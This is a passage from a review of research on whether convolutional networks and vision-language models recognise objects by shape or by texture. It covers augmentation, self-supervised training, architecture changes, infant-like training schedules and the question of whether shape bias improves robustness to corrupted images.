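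They infer that the texture bias comes from training on ImageNet, not from the networks' inductive biases. But the letter task determines which cue the network must learn, while photographs allow it to learn either. Hermann and Lampinen's artificial objects are closer to photographs in this respect, because shape and texture predicted the label equally well, and networks trained on them represented shape better than texture.

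### Crops, blur and noise

Training on ImageNet rarely uses whole photographs. The usual program crops a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the picture and resizes it to 224 pixels across. A square crop with 8% of the area of a square photograph is only 28% as wide. Such a crop from a picture of a cat may show just one ear or a piece of flank, but it is still labeled "cat". Many crops therefore contain fur but no complete outline.

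Hermann, Chen and Kornblith suspected that training on random crops favours texture. Their ResNet-50 had a shape-bias score of 19.5% when trained on random crops and 28.4% when trained on crops from the centre of each photograph. Centre crops also raised the scores of AlexNet, VGG-16 and Inception-ResNet v2, by between 4.6 and 9.3 points. Texture accuracy rose slightly in Inception-ResNet v2 as well, so its score increased only because it recognised more shapes.

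Centre crops also give the network less variety to learn from, and ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. When the researchers kept random crops but raised the smallest permitted area in steps from 8% to 64%, the score rose and ImageNet accuracy fell.

They then tried alterations that keep the outline but make the surface a less reliable cue. Colour distortion shifts or removes the colours, blur erases fine detail, and noise covers it with random speckle. Each works on any photograph without style transfer, and the program altered half of the images at random. The next table shows the results as the changes were added one at a time. ImageNet accuracy here counts only the network's first guess.

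| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape-bias score (%) | Shape accuracy (%) | Texture accuracy (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 |
| + alterations to 75% of images | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 |
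| + three times as much training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 |

(The first three figures in the blur row are identical to those the paper gives for noise on its own, so one set may be a copying mistake. The trend doesn't depend on it.)

Shape accuracy more than tripled, while the share of images that the network assigned to neither category barely changed, from 40% to 38%, so shape answers had largely replaced texture answers. ImageNet accuracy fell by 5.5 points, 2.4 of which were due to the larger crops. Training on Stylized-ImageNet alone produced the higher score of 81% but reduced accuracy more, with the network's top prediction correct for only 60.2% of ordinary photographs.

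Training settings unrelated to the images also affect the result. In a smaller experiment with 16 categories, networks trained with a higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment of the weights larger, gave more shape answers. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith suggest that larger adjustments make training noisier and so act somewhat like noise in the images.

### When the score rises because texture recognition falls

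Sobel filtering replaces a photograph with a map of how sharply the brightness changes at each point. This turns edges into bright lines, which might help a network learn shape. When Hermann, Chen and Kornblith applied the filter to half of the training images, the shape-bias score rose from 19.5% to 24.8%.

The accuracies behind the score are less encouraging. Shape accuracy rose by 1.1 points, from 11.7% to 12.8%, or about 13 of the 1,200 test images. Texture accuracy fell by 9.5 points, from 48.4% to 38.9%. If shape accuracy had risen by the same amount and texture accuracy had stayed where it was, the score would have been

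$$\frac{12.8}{12.8 + 48.4} \approx 20.9\%.$$

Only 1.4 of the 5.3 points would then remain. The rest of the increase depends on the network getting worse at texture. ImageNet accuracy also dropped to 71.2%. With centre crops, Sobel filtering didn't raise the score, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 69.7% to 52.4%.

Kim and colleagues reduced the precision of the weights in trained ResNets from 32 bits per number down to 2. The cue-conflict score rose as the precision fell, even though the networks were getting worse at recognising both shapes and textures on REFINED-BIAS.

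### Training without category labels

The labels might also be responsible. Many of ImageNet's dog breeds have similar outlines, and a network may need to use the texture of their coats to tell them apart. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith therefore compared ordinary supervised training with self-supervised training, in which the network learns from a task based on the images, without category labels.

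In one such task, the program rotates a photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network has to predict the angle. Textures such as fur look much the same at each angle, so they should be of little use. In the exemplar task, the network learns to produce similar feature vectors for different crops of one photograph. SimCLR does this too, but also distorts the colours and blurs the crops. BigBiGAN learns to generate images and to work backwards from an image to the numbers that would generate it. After each kind of training, the researchers froze the convolutional layers and trained a final classifier on ImageNet's labels.

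| Training task for ResNet-50 | Shape-bias score (%) | Shape accuracy (%) | Texture accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category labels | 21.9 | 13.5 | 48.2 |
| Rotation | 32.3 | 14.2 | 29.8 |
| Exemplar | 14.4 | 7.5 | 44.7 |
| BigBiGAN | 31.9 | 17.7 | 37.7 |
| SimCLR | 37.0 | 17.3 | 29.4 |
| Category labels, with SimCLR's alterations | 40.4 | 23.1 | 34.0 |

All six networks still answered by texture more often than by shape, so training without labels doesn't remove the bias. The rotation network scored higher almost entirely because it gave fewer texture answers, much like the network trained with Sobel filtering. The last two rows compare SimCLR, which had the highest score of the networks trained without labels, with a network trained with labels on the same altered images. The network trained with labels scored higher and recognised more shapes, so the alterations seem to matter more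 than the absence of labels. It also reached 76.3% on ImageNet, so a moderately higher score doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

The final classifier used ImageNet's labels, so it could have introduced a texture preference that the frozen layers lacked. This is unlikely, because in the researchers' nearest-neighbour test, which used no classifier, the rotation network gave the texture category for 42.7% of images and the shape category for 3.3%.

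### Changing the network instead of the images

If convolution itself caused the texture bias, replacing it should reduce the bias. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith replaced every convolutional layer in a ResNet-50 with local attention, which also combines neighbouring positions but uses weights that depend on what is at those positions rather than staying fixed. The attention network scored 20.2% for shape bias, and an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same training scored 23.2%. This is good evidence that fixed filters aren't the cause, but locality still could be, because each attention layer covers a window only seven positions wide.

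Designs modelled on the brain didn't reliably help either. CORnet is a family of networks whose layers correspond to stages of the primate visual system. The simplest member, CORnet-Z, scored 14.9%. CORnet-R, which feeds activity back into its own layers, scored 36.7%, but CORnet-S, the best of the three at predicting brain activity and behaviour, scored only 20.3%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, borrowed a different idea from the brain, sparse activity. In the first stage of a macaque's visual cortex, only four to six neurons in a thousand respond strongly to a given natural image. Their method, Top-K, imitates this by keeping the strongest responses in each feature map, for example the top 20% of positions, and setting the rest to zero.

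Adding Top-K to AlexNet and VGG-16 after training raised their shape-bias scores to about the level of the best vision transformers in Li and colleagues' comparison. The weights hadn't changed, so a network's preference depends partly on how it combines features it has already learned. A likely reason for the rise is that a texture activates its filters all over a region, while a distinctive contour activates its filters strongly in a few places. Top-K discards most positions, so it would remove more evidence for texture than for shape. When Li and colleagues generated images to match only the strongest responses in VGG-16, the images showed the main structures of a scene, while images matched to the weaker responses showed mostly local texture.

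They also trained a small network, ResNet-18, with and without Top-K on two sets of ten ImageNet categories with distinctive shapes. On stylised versions of the test photographs, Top-K raised accuracy from 49.3% to 55.4% for one set and from 52.4% to 59.7% for the other. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also rose by about two points. Unlike a shape-bias ratio, these accuracies can't rise just because the network has become worse at texture. Still, twenty categories are a narrow test, and the pruning that raised shape bias in the anagram study did little to help networks recognise how parts are arranged.

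*Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* is a less convincing attempt. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) describe texture bias as inherent to the convolutional architecture and try to counter it by changing max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of a feature map. They spread out the sampled positions, so that each three-by-three grid of positions covers a five-by-five area. They froze the other layers and retrained only the final classifier on six small image datasets. They compared the result with a network that had been trained on ImageNet with spread-out convolutional filters.

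| Images | Standard (%) | Spread-out pooling (%) | Spread-out filters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Silhouettes | 92.9 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Anime faces | 70.8 | 69.2 | 75.1 |
| Traffic signs | 84.7 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| Textures | 46.6 | 42.9 | 46.8 |
| Dog breeds | 71.5 | 58.7 | 45.0 |

Spread-out pooling helped with silhouettes and traffic signs but made the network slightly worse at sketches. Sawada and colleagues interpret the 12.8-point loss on dogs as reduced reliance on texture. The loss could equally reflect damage to the network, because the frozen filters now receive input they were not trained for. The network had also learned these breeds from ImageNet, so its accuracy on them had further to fall. The change also widens the network's view only slightly. The standard ResNeXt-50, the design they used, has a single max-pooling layer close to the input, and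 by the formula for receptive fields the change adds just four pixels.

The network with spread-out filters did better on all four collections where shape should matter. But it lost 26.5 points on dogs and none on pictures of textures, which is odd if it had simply stopped using texture. Sawada and colleagues didn't run a cue-conflict test on either network, so it is unknown whether the filters changed the preference for texture.

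### Is the bias in the data or the architecture?

Kayyam defends the architectural explanation most directly. Small receptive fields favour local patterns, and pooling discards the positions that define an outline. On this view, altered training images change a network's behaviour but not its underlying mechanism.

The evidence so far suggests that a preference for texture depends more on the training images, and how training presents them, than on the architecture. ResNet-50's shape-bias score ranged from about 20% to 81% with the architecture unchanged. In the shuffling test of *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, a modern training recipe had a similarly large effect on the same architecture. Most changes of architecture moved the score much less. Top-K is an exception, and BagNets show that an architecture can prevent a network from using global shape at all.

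Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, offer a way to combine the two explanations. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, meaning how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. To vary the two separately, they built artificial inputs from two numbers, $z_s$ and $z_c$:

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c.$$

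Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions, and a larger $\alpha$ makes a feature more available without making it more informative. The sign of $z_c$ matched the label 90% of the time. The sign of $z_s$ was less reliable in most of the experiments, but its $\alpha$ was up to 64 times that of $z_c$. The researchers compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier, which depends only on how informative the features are.

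Networks often relied more heavily on the more available feature than the best classifier did, and sometimes preferred it even though it was less reliable. This over-reliance grew with the number of layers. Networks that computed only weighted sums showed little of it, but a single layer that replaced negative sums with zero was enough to produce it. None of these networks was convolutional, so Hermann and colleagues also tested ResNet-18, which is convolutional, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the category. It favoured the larger object, even when the smaller one predicted the category more reliably.

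This account would make the bias architectural in a broad sense, since deep networks in general overuse whatever features are easy to extract. But which features are easy to extract depends on the images. Fur covers far more pixels than the edge of an ear, and the texture in a cue-conflict image covers all of it. If this account is right, Kayyam is correct that design contributes, but convolution is not the main cause.

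An experiment to separate the two views would need realistic images in which shape and texture predict the category equally often and are equally easy to extract from an untrained network. Stylized-ImageNet doesn't qualify, because texture doesn't predict the category in it. Kayyam's striped squares and Hermann and Lampinen's artificial objects let a network use either cue, but they gave opposite results, perhaps because a different cue was easier to extract in each. If the cues were matched and only convolutional networks preferred texture, the result would support Kayyam. The researcher would have to report shape and texture accuracy separately, because a loss in one could otherwise be mistaken for a gain in the other.

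Kayyam also predicts that networks taught to use shape will return to texture when the images change. Estimates by Islam's group weakly support this. A ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylised images, and then on ImageNet alone, ended up with only slightly more shape units than a network that had never seen stylised images. But training on ImageNet rewards using texture, so this return to texture is expected on both views. Continuing the training on images with matched cues would be a better test, because only an architectural preference should then make the network return to texture.

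## Effects of scale, language and infant-like visual experience

Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape-bias score to 81%, compared with 96% for people on the same test, but the network became much worse at recognising ordinary photographs. Researchers have since reached scores similar to or higher than 81% without using stylized images, by training larger networks on far more images, pairing the images with text, or degrading the early training images to imitate an infant's eyesight.

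### More images and larger networks

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, outlines and the cue-conflict images. The networks' training sets ranged from one million to nearly a billion images. No network matched people's shape bias, but vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most standard convolutional networks. Adversarial training also increased shape bias, and stronger adversarial training increased it more.

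Much of the gain in shape bias from adversarial training is probably a change in the ratio of shape to texture choices rather than an improvement in recognising shape. Kim's group later found that strong adversarial training made ResNet-50 worse at recognising outlines. In the 2021 tests, it also made networks more vulnerable to simple changes such as a 90-degree rotation.

Better evidence suggests that training on more images improves the use of shape itself. Standard convolutional networks trained on larger collections were considerably more accurate on a group of five image sets that included sketches, silhouettes and outlines. Silhouettes have no surface pattern, so a network can't do better on them just by getting worse at texture. But a collection of several hundred million web images probably includes many drawings and silhouettes, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity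 with such images.

Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether networks and people made mistakes on the same images. If a person is right on a share $p_h$ of the images and a network on a share $p_m$, the share on which they will agree by chance (both right or both wrong) is

$$e = p_h p_m + (1 - p_h)(1 - p_m).$$

Their measure, error consistency, corrects for chance as Fleiss' kappa does. For accuracies of 80% and 70%, chance agreement is 62%, so actual agreement of 81% would give an error consistency of (0.81 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or 0.5. On the five sets that included silhouettes and cue-conflict images, more accurate networks also made more human-like mistakes. On the other twelve, the best networks were more accurate than people but still made different mistakes.

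Two years later, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights came much closer to people on the cue-conflict test. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of 87% after training on about four billion images and further training on ImageNet. The score is a ratio, and the paper gives no separate figure for shape accuracy. However, the same version of the network also came closest to people's accuracy across the 2021 tests, which would be unlikely if it had lost the ability to recognise textures.

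Larger networks and more training data have not brought networks up to human performance at recognizing silhouettes. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks on 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). Some pictures were black silhouettes, some showed only a texture, and some showed many small copies of an object filling the frame. All the networks did worse than people on the silhouettes.

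### Learning from images paired with text

CLIP learns to give a picture and its caption similar feature vectors. It can then classify a new picture by finding the category name whose vector is most similar to the picture's. The widely used ViT-L/14 version, a vision transformer, has a shape-bias score of about 60%.

Training with text doesn't seem to explain CLIP's human-like behaviour by itself. Geirhos's group found that a ResNet-50 trained by CLIP's method did very poorly on the altered images. They also used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet, but a ResNet-50 trained on the new labels was no more robust than one trained on the originals. They infer that CLIP's method works well in combination with the transformer design. These experiments measured accuracy on altered images, not shape bias, so text may still affect whether a network relies on shape or texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised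 Vision Training* (2026) reports that guiding an image network with language during training shifted its answers markedly from texture towards shape on cue-conflict images made from a small version of ImageNet.

Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, consist of an image encoder such as CLIP connected to a large language model. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested such models on the original cue-conflict images. In one task, the model chose the best description from a lettered list of the 16 categories. In the other, it wrote a short caption, and a program found the category name closest to the caption in meaning.

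The models' shape-bias scores on the multiple-choice task ranged from 53% to 74%. For models that could do both tasks, scores averaged 61.6% with multiple choice and 63.9% with captions. Gavrikov and colleagues also report how often the answer matched either the image's shape or its texture. Multiplying that share by the shape-bias score gives an estimate of shape accuracy.

With multiple choice, 78.9% of answers matched one of the cues, so the models gave the shape category for roughly 49% of the images and the texture category for 30%. ResNet-50 gives the shape category for 14% and the texture category for 52%. The models therefore recognise far more shapes than ResNet-50, although being given the 16 options may help. Captions have a slightly higher shape-bias score only because the ratio of shape to texture answers is higher. Only 71.0% of captions matched either cue, so shape accuracy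 was about 45%, lower than with multiple choice.

### What the language model adds to the encoder

Gavrikov and colleagues compared each of eleven full models with its own encoder to separate the contributions of the encoder and the language model. The table shows the four models whose shape-bias scores differed significantly from their encoders' scores, with changes in percentage points.

| Full model | Change in shape-bias score | Change in answers matching either cue |
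|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | +7.4 | −14.4 |
| LLaVA v1.5 13B | +4.2 | −3.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | −3.9 | −9.9 |
| Emu2-Chat | −9.5 | −11.1 |

Across all eleven models, the changes in the score average almost exactly zero. Adding a language model therefore doesn't generally increase shape bias, and most of the models' advantage over ResNet-50 must already be present in the encoder. This conclusion is more modest than the claim by Gavrikov and colleagues that vision-language models have an inherent tendency towards shape that a plain encoder lacks.

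Even the largest increase in shape bias may not reflect better use of shape. If InstructBLIP's encoder matched one of the cues on 90% of images and had a shape bias of 60%, its shape accuracy would be 54%. The full model would then match a cue on 75.6% of images with a shape bias of 67.4%, so its shape accuracy would fall to 51%. With the same starting figures, LLaVA v1.5 13B's shape accuracy would rise slightly, to about 56%.

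The language model does affect how the cues compete in a single image. Three models that Gavrikov and colleagues examined closely assigned nearly all the probability to one answer. LLaVA-NeXT 7B's two most probable answers included both the shape and the texture category for only 17.7% of images. The language model seems to use one cue and discard the other, even when the encoder has supplied both.

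The wording of the question can partly change whether a model chooses shape or texture. Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to identify the "primary shape" or the "primary texture", and had another language model repeatedly write new prompts, using the scores of earlier ones as feedback. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the shape-bias score ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt. The share of answers matching either cue hardly changed, so the prompts moved answers from one cue to the other. The automatic search used the test images, so the same prompts might have less effect on new images.

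Prompts that asked for texture usually changed the score more than prompts that asked for shape, perhaps because the models already favoured shape. None of the prompts brought a model close to 96%. People whom Geirhos's group told to ignore shape also kept a shape bias of about 70%, perhaps only because the textures were hard to identify.

### New names and bare outlines

*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tests new categories, whereas cue-conflict images test familiar ones. The researchers created pictures of 90 objects and gave each object a made-up name. A third were familiar things such as chairs, a third were hybrids such as a boar crossed with a toaster, and a third were entirely new. An image generator then altered the objects in up to 20 steps, for example by removing parts, deforming the shape or changing the surface.

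Five vision-language models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw each original with its name, then an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have that name. Thirty people rated 800 of the same pairs. For both people and models, adding or removing parts lowered the ratings most, followed by deforming the shape. Changing the colour or background had almost no effect on most models' ratings.

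The models extended names much more readily than people did. After ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating was below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6. Part of this difference seems to come from a tendency to agree. When Tür and colleagues showed one of the models, Qwen2-VL, pairs of completely different objects, it rated 30% of them 6.

This makes the result weaker evidence of a shape bias than the children's forced choice between a shape match and a texture match. The steps also differ in size. One step of the texture change blends in a twentieth of a new surface, while one step of part removal can remove a whole limb, so the order of the ratings may depend on how much each step changed the object. The comparison with people is fairer because they saw the same pairs.

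*BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested how well 26 vision-language models could name objects from full-colour images and from silhouettes. The hardest set consisted of 1,160 Pokémon, cartoon creatures from a video game series. The table shows how often some of the models gave the exact name.

| Model | Full colour (%) | Silhouette (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2 | 23.0 |
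| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 53.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.3 | 8.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 13.4 | 3.1 |

Baranwal and colleagues describe a severe collapse in accuracy across all models, which they call the "Texture Bias Cliff", but Claude Haiku 4.5 lost almost none of its accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept more than four fifths. The loss also depended heavily on the objects. Across 16 models with downloadable weights, average accuracy fell from 41.4% to 6.2% on ImageNet categories, but only from 47.5% to 46.5% on thin objects.

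Silhouettes lack shading, colour and internal contours as well as texture, so "texture bias" is too narrow an explanation for the losses. The silhouettes were also white on black, and VGG-19 had recognised far fewer of Baker's silhouettes in that format than in black on white.

Baranwal and colleagues also claim that larger models do no better, because silhouette accuracy stayed between about 1% and 5% in models with 1 to 26 billion weights. But these models could rarely name the Pokémon even in full colour, so the test was unlikely to reveal an advantage of size.

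Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* reports that young children recognised eight familiar categories about as well from silhouettes as from realistic images, and less well from blurred images. Naming one of eight familiar things is much easier than naming one of 1,160 Pokémon, so these results can't be compared directly with the models' scores.

### Training on an infant's view of the world

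Newborns see a blurred, faint and nearly colourless world, and their sight takes years to mature. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated this development in training. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25, assigned each pass through the training set a simulated age, and degraded the photographs to match that age.

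The first change is blur, to imitate poor acuity. If $x$ is visual acuity as a fraction of normal and the image is $w$ pixels wide, the width of the blur in pixels is

$$\sigma = 4 \cdot \frac{20/600}{x} \cdot \frac{w}{100}.$$

An acuity of 20/600 means seeing at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can see at 600 feet. For an image 224 pixels wide, this corresponds to a blur of about 9 pixels, compared with 0.3 pixels at normal acuity.

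The second change imitates low contrast sensitivity, the inability to see faint differences between light and dark. The program breaks the image into waves of different widths and directions (a Fourier transform) and deletes those whose power is below a threshold. At an age of $t$ months, the threshold is

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\, \beta\, (1 - C_t)}{\max(\lfloor t/\lambda \rfloor, 1)},$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity, which rises from 0 to 1. The settings $\beta$ and $\lambda$ control how strict the threshold is at birth and how quickly it falls. With $\beta = 0.0001$ and no contrast sensitivity, the program deletes every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. The strong, broad waves that remain mostly carry the large structure of the scene.

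Finally, the program mixes each photograph with a grey copy. The share of the coloured version rises with age until the colours are normal.

Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings on a small dataset and kept three, in which the network's simulated age rose by one, two or four months with each pass through the training data. They then trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0% on ordinary photographs. The four-month schedule raised the shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. The two-month schedule reached a shape bias of 83%, but its accuracy was 4.3 points lower than with ordinary training. The one-month schedule reached a shape bias of 90%. It had scored 94% on the small dataset, but the 90% is the fairer figure because Lu and colleagues had chosen the schedule for its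 high shape bias there.

These scores are medians over the 16 shape categories, so they are not exactly comparable with scores that pool all the answers. Lu and colleagues call the result the strongest reliance on shape yet reported, but Gavrikov's group had already noted that classifiers built from image-generating models reach human levels of shape bias.

### Which part of the schedule matters

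Lu and colleagues trained further networks with every combination of the three changes. Contrast development alone gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 85% for the full schedule in this experiment. Acuity alone gave 41%, and acuity with colour gave 44%. Lu and colleagues write in their methods section that contrast alone "matched" the full schedule, which is inconsistent with these figures. Each condition used a single network, but the random seed is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 41% and 73%.

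This may explain why earlier experiments with blur were less successful. Lu and colleagues note that training with fixed stages of blur had made networks more robust but left their shape bias far below people's. In their own experiment, even gradually decreasing the blur added only seven points to the ordinary network's score.

The order of the images also matters. When the researchers shuffled the simulated ages, the network saw the same kinds of degraded images but gave fewer shape answers and more texture answers than with the chronological schedule. The effect of early experience also seems to last. Each pass simulates two months, so the network reaches age 25 after 150 of its 300 passes and presumably sees clear photographs from then on. It still scored 83%, which counts against Kayyam's prediction that networks return to texture when the training images change.

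A second test, IllusionBench, measures accuracy rather than a ratio, and its results suggest that the networks had become better at using shape. In its images, the parts of a scene, such as a forest or a city, form the large shape of something else, such as a teapot. The ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of images, and the network with the slowest schedule did so in 36.2%. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images identified it in only 14.3%, despite its high cue-conflict score.

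Lu and colleagues also report that their network beat GPT-4o (15.2%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.2%), even though they had told those models to look for the shape. But the printed prompt only contains an instruction to choose one of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. A model that named the scene followed that instruction, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether it could see the shape.

It is also unclear whether the schedule teaches a network how an object's parts fit together. A network might do well on both tests just by relying on coarse detail and ignoring fine detail. The visual anagrams, in which the same tiles form two animals, would be a better check. Some networks trained on images with text already perform nearly as well as people on these anagrams.

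### Robustness, and children treated for cataracts

The infant-like schedule also made networks more robust. On images severely degraded by noise, blur or bad weather, the network trained with the middle schedule was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one. It was three to four times as accurate on images with severe quality loss, such as from heavy compression. Its advantage on blurred images is expected because it had trained on them, but the schedule did not include rain or snow.

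Under projected gradient descent, a standard attack that changes pixels slightly to mislead the network, accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the ordinary network. The strongest version of this attack was very mild, changing each pixel value by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a quarter of one brightness step in a normal digital image.

Other experiments support the general idea of starting with poor images. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained networks without labels on object videos whose images became sharper and more colourful during training. The networks learned to treat neighbouring frames as similar, and they became better at recognising degraded images. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025) also reports more human-like processing of global shape after training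 that follows human development.

Infants' changing viewpoints may matter as well as image quality. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, found that transformers changed from relying on colour to relying on shape when they learned from the views of an agent moving through the world. They attribute the change to seeing each object from many angles.

Lu and colleagues also cite evidence from children born with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. Even after surgery, some of these children have lasting difficulty recognising how parts are arranged, particularly in faces. This may be because they missed the normal period of blurred but gradually improving vision, or because they went months or years without useful sight. The children's results therefore don't establish that the blur itself is beneficial. In experiments with networks, researchers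 can vary blur and contrast separately.

Some ability to recognise shape appears soon after surgery. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* describes three children who had to point to the shape that matched one they were touching. Four to six days after their operations, two children born with cataracts in both eyes were each right on nine trials out of ten, where guessing would give five. The third, who had a cataract in only one eye before surgery, was right on six. Three children are too few to show what is typical, but the two high scores suggest that matching simple shapes doesn't require years of gradually improving sight.

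## Whether more shape bias makes networks more reliable

The paper that introduced the cue-conflict test claimed that shifting networks towards shape improves their robustness, but later experiments have mostly counted against this, at least as a general rule. Many researchers expect greater shape bias to make networks more robust, and the infant-like training schedule of Lu and colleagues did raise both together. *ODF-Net* (November 2026), a paper on recognising degraded images, still repeats the claim.

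### Why shape should help

Geirhos and colleagues assume that noise, rain and snow easily distort the fine patterns on an object's surface but leave its shape relatively stable. A network that recognises objects by shape should therefore keep working when the weather or the camera is bad. They add that recognising objects by shape would also explain why people cope so well with distorted images.

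They tested the idea on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. If $E_{c,s}$ is the share of images that a network misclassifies with corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its mean corruption error is

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_s E_{c,s}}{\sum_s E_{c,s}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

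A network that gets 60% of the noisy images wrong where AlexNet gets 80% wrong scores 75 for noise, and lower is better.

Geirhos and colleagues also built an object detector on top of each network. A detector has to name the objects in a photograph and draw a rectangle around each, so they expected a grasp of outlines to be useful. The table shows their results for four ResNet-50s, with detection as a score out of 100. The shape-bias scores are later measurements by Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*

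| Training images | Shape-bias score (%) | Mean corruption error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21 | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 81 | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| Both | 33 | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet alone | 20 | 73.8 | 75.1 |

Training on both collections reduced the error for 13 of the 15 corruptions, although none of them were in the training data. This was notable because earlier work had found that training on one kind of distortion generally did not help with others.

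But a higher shape-bias score didn't always bring larger gains. The network with by far the highest score had a slightly worse corruption error than the ordinary network and was no better at detection. The best detector, which Geirhos and colleagues named Shape-ResNet, had no more shape bias than the ordinary network, because the final round of training on ImageNet had removed its extra shape bias. Shape-ResNet still kept about two fifths of the improvement in corruption error and all of the improvement in detection.

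The stylised-only network was much less accurate than the ordinary network on clean photographs, so corruption reduced its accuracy by less. On Gavrikov and Keuper's slightly larger set of corruptions, it kept 66% of its clean accuracy, while the ordinary network kept 54%. That fits the 2019 argument, but the stylised-only network still made slightly more mistakes on corrupted images, with an accuracy of 39.8% compared with the ordinary network's 41.1%.

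The effect also depended on the kind of corruption. Training only on stylised images lowered the error for Gaussian noise from 79.8 to 71.2, but raised it from 74.7 to 88.8 for defocus blur and from 79.9 to 90.9 for zoom blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain an unusual amount of fine detail and that the network had learned to rely on sharp edges. If so, the second premise fails for blur, because blur softens an object's contours as well as its surface.

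### Shape bias without the paintings

Stylising photographs makes texture useless as a cue, but it also gives the network much more varied images to learn from. Either effect could improve robustness. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two effects by training a small ResNet on 20 ImageNet categories.

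Some of their networks learned from edge maps, which keep an object's contours and discard its texture. Others learned from stylised photographs, or from edge maps repainted in the styles of paintings. Still others learned from equal blends of each repainted edge map and its original photograph, which brought back the natural texture. All the networks except the ordinary one were trained first on their special images and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so general ability can't explain the differences between them.

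The answers in the next table are counts out of 100 cue-conflict images. The last column is accuracy averaged over the 15 corruptions.

| Special training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
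| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but made the network slightly less accurate on corrupted images. The network trained on blended images was the most robust, although it gave only 22 shape answers. Across the six networks, the correlation between shape answers and accuracy on corrupted images is practically zero ($r = -0.04$, calculated from the table). Repainting the edge maps, however, raised accuracy on corrupted images by almost ten points.

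Taking the styles from other photographs in the collection worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation helps because the network trains on strongly altered images that still resemble natural ones, and that the increased shape bias is a by-product.

The experiment is good evidence that getting a network to give more shape answers is not enough to make it more reliable. It doesn't rule out every use of shape, though. A network trained on edge maps learns about thin, sharp contours, which noise and blur both damage, and a network that relied on coarse outlines might do better.

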